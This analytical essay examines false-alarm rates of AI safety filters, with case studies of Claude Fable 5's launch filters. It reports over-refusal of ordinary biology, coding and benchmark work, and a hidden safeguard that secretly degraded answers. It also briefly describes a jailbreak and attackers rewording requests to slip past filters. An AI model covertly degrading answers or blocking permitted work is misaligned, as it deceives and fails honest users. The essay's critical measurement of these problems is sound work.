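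Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple set its match threshold by assuming a photo library larger than any real customer's and finding a threshold that met the target. If false matches are independent, their number in a library follows a Poisson distribution. At a false match rate of 1 in a million per photo, a threshold of 30 matches meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos.

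For ordinary libraries, even a threshold far below 30 would greatly reduce the number of people flagged by mistake. Suppose 100 million people have 10,000 innocent photos each. At the assumed rate, about 995,000 of them would have at least one false match, about 5,000 would have at least two, and about 17 would have at least three. With a threshold of 30, there would be practically no chance of flagging any of them by accident, even if the rate were 100 times higher.

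Those calculations all assume that mistakes are independent, and critics had good reason to doubt that. Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that the program might not treat all kinds of images alike. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) later confirmed the second point in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photos without people and found no two different photos with the same code. Among the same number of celebrity portraits, they found 12 false matches, and heavy blurring raised the number to 270. Apple reproduced their results.

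Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also project that in a collection of 100 million heavily blurred faces, 78% would share a code with another photo. That figure counts matches between any two photos in the collection, whereas Apple would have compared each photo only with its database of illegal images, so it doesn't predict how Apple's plan would have performed. The 12 matches among unblurred portraits came from about 20 billion pairs. At that rate, if Apple's database had contained 200,000 similar portraits, about one innocent portrait in 8,600 would have matched, more than 100 times Apple's assumed rate.

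Someone with 10,000 such portraits would expect only one or two false matches, far below the match threshold of 30. The greater danger is a set of nearly identical photos, such as dozens of shots of one face taken within a minute. NeuralHash is designed to give such photos the same code, so one false match could turn into dozens. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the threshold and human review can greatly reduce errors. Either the second program or the reviewers might have caught these false matches.

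People could also cause false alarms deliberately, because researchers soon learned to alter innocent images to give them a chosen code. Educated Guesswork lists three defences in Apple's design: a secret database, the second program and human review.

Apple published the threshold of 30 only after widespread criticism of the plan, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. It later withdrew the plan over privacy and security objections, so there is no live rate to compare with the estimate. A lower false alarm rate would not have addressed much of the criticism, which concerned the scanning of people's own devices and the possibility that governments would extend it to other material.

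### The threshold that the costs imply

Costs can be added to the example with a simple formula. Write *c* for the cost of a false alarm and *h* for the cost of missing a harmful request. Then

expected cost = false alarms × *c* + missed harmful requests × *h*

If a false alarm costs $1 and a missed harmful request costs $10,000, the filter in the example costs 5,000 × $1 + 10 × $10,000 = $105,000 a day. Without a filter, the 100 harmful requests would cost $1 million a day. With these invented costs, the filter is well worth having even though 98% of its alarms are false.

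The formula also implies a threshold. If a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *h*. The developer should flag it when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

With the costs above, that means flagging any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

A filter's score often differs from the probability that a request is harmful in real traffic. If half of the filter's training examples were harmful, a score of 0.99 may mean that the request has a 99% chance of being harmful in a similar mixture. In traffic where one request in 100,000 is harmful, a request with the same score has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. After this correction, the threshold of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a score of about 0.91, provided the scores were accurate probabilities for the training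 mixture.

Developers can avoid converting scores by comparing the total cost at several thresholds. The detection rates in this table are invented.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms per day | Missed per day | Cost if *h* = $100 | Cost if *h* = $1,000 | Cost if *h* = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70% | 1,000 | 30 | $4,000 | $31,000 | $301,000 |
| 0.05% | 90% | 5,000 | 10 | $6,000 | $15,000 | $105,000 |
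| 0.5% | 97% | 50,000 | 3 | $50,300 | $53,000 | $80,000 |

Each setting has the lowest cost in one of the last three columns. Moving from the second row to the third catches seven more harmful requests but adds 45,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request costs at least 6,400 times as much as a false alarm.

The table also shows why developers should compare filters at the false-positive rate they will use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a safety classifier reason before answering improved its overall accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the classifier caught only 13.8% of harmful text with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

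The weak point of the calculation is *h*. Most missed requests about weapons lead to nothing, but one could contribute to a disaster. If the chance is one in a million and the damage would be $10 billion, *h* is $10,000. If the chance is one in 100 million, *h* is $100, and the best setting moves from the bottom row to the top. Nobody can measure such a chance, so the formula may be more useful in reverse, to show what a chosen threshold implies about the developer's priorities. For example, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology at the launch of Claude Fable 5, it was implicitly treating a missed request as very costly compared with a false alarm. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut those blocks by about 85%.

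The cost of a false alarm also depends on how many the same user has already had. A user may ignore one refusal but cancel a subscription after the twentieth, so 1,000 false alarms concentrated on 50 specialists can cost more than 1,000 spread over 952 people.

### Refusals, fallbacks, silent changes, reviews and bans

The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the system does after a flag.

| Response | What an honest user loses | Other costs |
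|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer, and time spent rephrasing | The developer may lose a customer |
| Fallback | Some of the answer's quality | The developer has to run a second model |
| Silent change | The ability to tell that the answer is worse | Anyone who relies on the answer may suffer, and the developer gets fewer complaints |
| Human review | Time and privacy | The developer pays reviewers, even when a flag is correct |
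| Account ban | The whole product, including for unrelated work | The developer loses a customer and has to handle appeals |

Falling back to a weaker model usually seems less disruptive than refusing, because the user still gets an answer. The weaker model may answer a simple question just as well, but on a long agent task it may make a mistake that takes longer to fix than a refusal would have taken to work around.

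A silent change means giving the user an altered or deliberately weaker answer without saying so. This makes it harder for attackers to learn what the filter detects, but it could be the most harmful response to an honest user. A chemist can look elsewhere after a refusal, but may use a subtly wrong answer. Since few users would notice the change, the developer could learn almost nothing about the false alarm rate from a low number of complaints.

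Each response should have its own threshold because a false alarm costs more with some responses than with others. Suppose again that missing a harmful request costs $10,000, and that a false alarm costs $0.10 with a fallback, $1 with a refusal and $500 with a ban. Under the formula, a fallback is justified at a 0.001% chance of harm, a refusal at 0.01% and a ban at 4.8%. A typical flag in the example has a 1.8% chance of being correct, which is enough to justify a refusal but not a ban. If the filter closed an account after every flag, it could wrongly ban up to 5,000 people a day. This comparison is simplified, because a fallback may still give an attacker some help and a ban may prevent later attempts.

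### What companies have measured

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. In the table below, the first row comes from Anthropic (2025), the second from a January update (Anthropic, 2026), and the third from Anthropic's July 2026 update. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful share of appeals |
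|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and its overturned bans about 25-fold. This could mean that the bans became less accurate, or that Anthropic became more willing to reverse them. The figures don't give a false alarm rate for its safety filters, because they also include bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

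Anthropic's figures don't show how many people it wrongly banned. The 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum if the appeal decisions were right, since some honest users don't appeal. If everyone banned in early 2026 had been as likely to win an appeal as those who did appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. To get an account back, an honest user has to log in to it and fill out a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Users with individual plans can still export their data.

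Meta has published a lower false positive rate for its detection of child abuse images, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report as 0.12% for 2024, after appeals. A figure based on appeals is probably a share of the items Meta acted on, not of all the photos it scanned, so it can't be compared with Apple's 1 in a million.

Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. These figures cover customers who did break the rules, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of false alarms.

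No AI developer appears to have published how many users leave after a false alarm, how much revenue it loses as a result, or how many hours its reviewers spend on flags and appeals. If each of the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic took ten minutes to review, the total would be about 66,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for 70 people.

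## Filters that misfired after release

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of safety filters that misfired after release. Its filters were already blocking school biology questions when Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. From July, a retrained filter also interrupted routine programming more often. Anthropic changed the filters four times in three months and published a figure with most of the changes.

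A filter can misfire after release for several reasons. The estimate made before release may have been wrong, or it may have been correct on average but too low for a badly affected group. The developer may have chosen to block harmless requests. Or the filter, the model or the policy may have changed after the estimate.

| Date (2026) | Change | Figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development | Filters trigger in under 5% of sessions; the frontier AI safeguard affects about 0.03% of traffic |
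| 11 June | The frontier AI safeguard, at first hidden from users, becomes visible | None |
| 1 July | Return after a suspension, with a retrained cybersecurity filter | None for false alarms |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cybersecurity filter | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

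Distillation here means training a competing model on Claude's answers. The suspension began on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to the model.

### What the 5% figure measured

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure of 0.05% of queries that some accounts give is for a different system, which Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's filters covered most of biology and chemistry and a good deal of cybersecurity, so there is no reason to expect the same rate.

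The two figures can both be correct because they use different units. If a filter had an independent 0.05% chance of flagging each request, about 5% of 100-request sessions would contain a flag, but only about 0.5% of ten-request sessions would. Anthropic didn't say how long the sessions were.

The 5% figure is a poor measure of false alarms because it covers all the filters together and includes flags on real attacks. It is also an average, so it could stay at 5% even if a filter blocked every request on one subject. Anthropic described the evidence as early data on the day the model opened to the public, so it must have come from testing or from people with early access.

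It is hard to say whether the estimate was right, because there is no rate for the public's sessions in June to compare it with. In August and September, Anthropic announced only reductions relative to earlier filters, not new session rates.

The same flag also had different consequences in different products. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic explained that its apps would pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. On the API, which companies use to build their own products, the filter would block the request unless the customer had set up a fallback. Anthropic said it had prioritized robustness and coverage so it could launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

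### The safeguard that users couldn't see

One launch filter targeted work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. According to the original system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users would not see this safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer, but the system would make the answer less useful, for example by rewriting the prompt or altering the model's internal computations. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

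Those two numbers imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests (0.03% / 0.1%). If they sent ten times the average, it would still affect at least 3%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both numbers, since the first alone would have made the burden look trivial.

The 0.03% figure was a forecast of how much traffic the filter would affect, not how often it would be wrong. Outsiders would have struggled to check either number, because a poor answer looked the same whether or not the filter had affected it.

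The complaints were about the safeguard's secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic, protested within hours of the launch. The company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained its original choice. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to achieve, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it passes, which pushes the developer to block a wider range of requests than the ones it is targeting.

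If that is right, the response to a flag helps determine the false alarm rate, and a rate estimated for a hidden filter doesn't apply to a visible one. Anthropic seems to have expected this. When it announced the change, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The revised system card has no new percentage for this safeguard, only a statement that it should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

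The increase, if there was one, may not have lasted. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the frontier AI, biology and distillation filters among those with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates.

### School biology

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology on purpose. Its earlier filters had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company no longer trusted that coverage because its new models could do real laboratory planning and design. One test involved predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, a skill that helps with gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

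Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. The narrower filter arrived 59 days after launch, within that estimate. People who wanted help with programming or law got the model two months earlier than they otherwise might have, while biologists saw a notice that an older model was answering.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June, is the best outside evidence of the effect. The tester asked Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from the MMLU exam, using a separate run of Claude Code for each question and requiring a single-letter answer. Opus 4.8 had no blocks under the same conditions, so the prompts and the software can't explain Fable 5's blocks.

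| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

The intervals are rough because the first 15 questions in a file aren't a random sample, but they are narrow enough to show that the filter treated school biology very differently from mathematics.

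The overall block rate, 43 of 120 questions or 36%, isn't very informative because it mostly reflects the choice of subjects. If the tester had added three more subjects with no blocks, like philosophy, the rate would have been 26%. The total also includes 30 questions on virology and computer security, which the tester had expected the filters to flag. Leaving them out gives 32 of 90, which is also 36%, but only because the filters blocked most of the virology questions and none of the computer security ones.

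The tester also strongly emphasises that the filter blocked more school biology questions than virology questions. With 15 questions in each group, that difference could easily be chance. If the filter had treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. The test does show that the filter wasn't letting basic coursework through while stopping more specialised questions.

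None of the 45 questions on the other three subjects was blocked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A filter that blocked 5% of such questions would still have about a 10% chance of blocking none of the 45.

No computer security questions were blocked, which is consistent with the policy Anthropic published in July. It lists education, certifications and historical vulnerabilities among the benign uses. The filter was meant to stop people from carrying out attacks, and answering exam questions about security isn't an attack. At launch, the biology filter did not distinguish benign uses such as education from harmful ones.

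The school biology blocks therefore came from a deliberate decision, and the 5% average did not show how that decision would affect a biology teacher. Fifteen exam questions were enough to find the problem, and Anthropic already knew about it. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at the company, told Goldman on launch day that some benign requests would initially be blocked. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A table of rates by subject in the announcement would have shown users what to expect.

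### What outside testers ran into

Independent organisations that test AI models met the same filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results.

| Tester or benchmark | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 refused 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks |
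| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Fable 5 refused nearly 100% |

None of these rates estimates the rate an ordinary user would see, because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than everyday traffic does. But Artificial Analysis ran its tests before launch and found that most of its fallbacks were on science questions, so an outsider with early access could see where the filters would cause trouble before the public did.

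Results from Vals AI show that an average can hide a large drop in one subject. The company scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

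The two scores differ only on questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the fall means that Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the set. Anthropic's 2025 filter, which covered only chemical weapons, had flagged 26% of GPQA's chemistry questions in tests by Sharma and colleagues. That result was a reason to expect a much broader filter to do badly on GPQA.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, are harder to interpret. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters sent work to Opus 4.8. If 35% of tasks had been in the second group, the combined rate would have been 21.0%, but the article gives 22.0%. The testers may have weighted the tasks or counted some refusals differently.

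Testers also had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. A company estimating its own false alarm costs could make the same mistake, noticing weaker answers without realizing that a filter had caused them.

### Blocked at "hello"

Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported the day after Fable 5 launched that it was refusing customers' harmless questions. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer describes asking "What is protein?" and being downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

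The protein question falls under biology, so the block was probably intended at launch, but a block on "hello" needs another explanation. Anthropic notes on its help page that the filters read everything the model reads, including files, search results, connected services and the model's memory of earlier conversations. The filter may therefore treat a greeting from someone whose project folder contains a paper on viruses differently from the same greeting in an empty chat. That may not be what happened here, but it's plausible, and a benign test set of separate prompts could never reveal it.

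The same page describes how one flag can lead to others. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. A count of flagged requests could therefore count one mistake more than once and understate how much of the conversation it affects.

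Complaints like these prove that errors happen, but not how often. A filter that wrongly interrupts one in 10,000 sessions has a good error rate, but in a product with a million sessions a day it still annoys 100 users daily, more than enough for a news story. People are also more likely to share a block on "hello" than one on a question about toxin doses, although the latter may be far more common.

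The cost to Anthropic is just as hard to measure from anecdotes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. His account is useful evidence that false alarms can drive business away, but it comes from one person whose company benefits when customers use several models, and it includes no figures.

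### The July filter and routine coding

The next misfire followed an attack on Fable 5's filters, in which researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

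In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the reported technique had exposed nothing dangerous. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but warned that this filter would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

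These were false alarms even under Anthropic's policy, which lists debugging and fixing known vulnerabilities as benign. Biology questions in June were different because the policy was designed to send most of them elsewhere.

A later change to the filter caused the increase in false alarms, so any estimate from before 9 June was out of date by 1 July. But Anthropic knew about the increase before the relaunch, so it had presumably run the new filter on some benign coding requests. It published the new filter's detection rate but not the matching false alarm rate. Readers needed both to judge the trade-off because, by Anthropic's own account, most of the new filter's gain was in blocking low-risk work. Without the change, though, the model might have stayed offline for longer.

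Programmers were likely to notice even a small increase per request, because a coding agent sends so many requests in one session.

### The 85% cut in biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced its biology filter, retrained on rewritten rules. Experts inside and outside the company had commented on the changes, and its staff had checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework would now reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5.

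In testing, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* instead describes the number as an 85% drop in how often the filters fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Suppose the old filter had caused 1,000 biology fallbacks. Under the first version, the new filter would cause 150 on the same traffic. The new filter is still supposed to stop virology, toxicology and harmful requests, so unless it misses some that the old one caught, at most 150 of the original fallbacks could have been on such requests. The rest, at least 850, would have been on requests that the August policy allows. The second version leaves out harmful and dual-use requests, so it can't be used to estimate their share.

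The first version is probably more reliable, because it comes from the update announcement itself and states what was counted. If it is correct, the great majority of biology fallbacks at launch were on harmless requests that the June policy was meant to block.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how often fallbacks still occur. If biology fallbacks had occurred in 2% of sessions, an 85% cut would leave 0.3%, but Anthropic published neither the old rate nor the new one. The cut was uneven by design, so a nurse may now see almost no fallbacks while a toxicologist sees as many as before. Constantin noted at the time that the filter still barred virology and toxicology. Repeating the 120-question test on the new filter would take little effort and would show how much school biology still triggers it.

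Anthropic charges API customers for some of the remaining blocks, specifically when the biology, distillation or frontier AI filter stops a request before the model has produced any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, and Anthropic chose those categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates. A toxicologist may therefore be charged for many requests that the biology filter is meant to block.

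### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a new cybersecurity filter. It said the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Both claims can be exactly true only if correct flags also fell by 60% or if nearly all the interventions had been false alarms. It seems more likely that Anthropic measured one quantity and described it in two ways.

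Part of the drop came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter had often blocked. When a developer stops blocking a type of request, interventions fall even if the filter is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. To separate the effect of the policy change from any improvement in the filter's accuracy, Anthropic would need to classify one set of requests under the new policy and run both filters on it.

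For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then compared how many of these each filter blocked. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The company's old logs, sorted by a model, are a much better basis for a forecast than exam questions or a public chat log because the requests came from its own customers doing the kind of work that the filter tends to interrupt. But the sorting model may share the filter's mistakes, and customers may have given the older models easier tasks.

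Anthropic's second test covered searches for vulnerabilities and used requests that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample left out any the probes missed. If the filter tends to respond to the same features as the probes, its block rate on this sample would be higher than its rate on all such searches.

Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in the new filter because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, and said the filter would still block some benign work. Requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, do penetration testing or write exploits still went to an Opus model. On its help page, the company tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity.

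The filters also affected Anthropic's own benchmark results. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic scored Fable 5 zero on every task that triggered a filter. It did not report how many tasks this affected, but it acknowledged that filters had probably lowered both models' scores on some tests.

In October, Anthropic described another layer of protection in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude has answered, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. On Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

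A 1% false alarm rate would be unacceptable for a blocking filter in a product with millions of users. Here the flag comes too late to stop the answer, so an honest user loses nothing at that moment. Instead, reviewers have to sort through about 10,000 false flags for every million benign conversations. To help them, Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. If the stronger classifier also decided which flags were false, the 1% figure could be too low, because any harmless conversation that both systems flagged would count as a correct detection.

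### Sorting the causes

The table assigns a main cause to each misfire and gives a test that could have revealed it in advance.

| Misfire | Main cause | Test that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| School biology blocked at launch | Deliberate choice, hidden by the session average | A few exam questions per subject |
| Very low scores on science benchmarks | The same choice | The benchmarks themselves |
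| Hidden safeguard falling on a few organisations | Average that hid a group | Flag rates for each customer |
| More interruptions to coding from July | Later change to the filter | The same benign coding requests, run through the old and new filters |
| Block on "hello" | Unknown | Whole sessions, including files and memory |

None of these cases clearly involved a wrong estimate. That is weaker evidence that pre-release estimates are accurate than it seems, because Anthropic published so few that later data could have contradicted. "Under 5% of sessions" is a loose limit, and the warning about coding in July included no number. OpenAI's warning before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, can't be proved wrong either.

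Uber's filter for customer-facing agents suggests that another cause is leaving part of the system out of the estimate. The filter's length limit may reject more requests than its deciding model wrongly blocks, and an estimate of that model's false alarms alone would miss those rejections.
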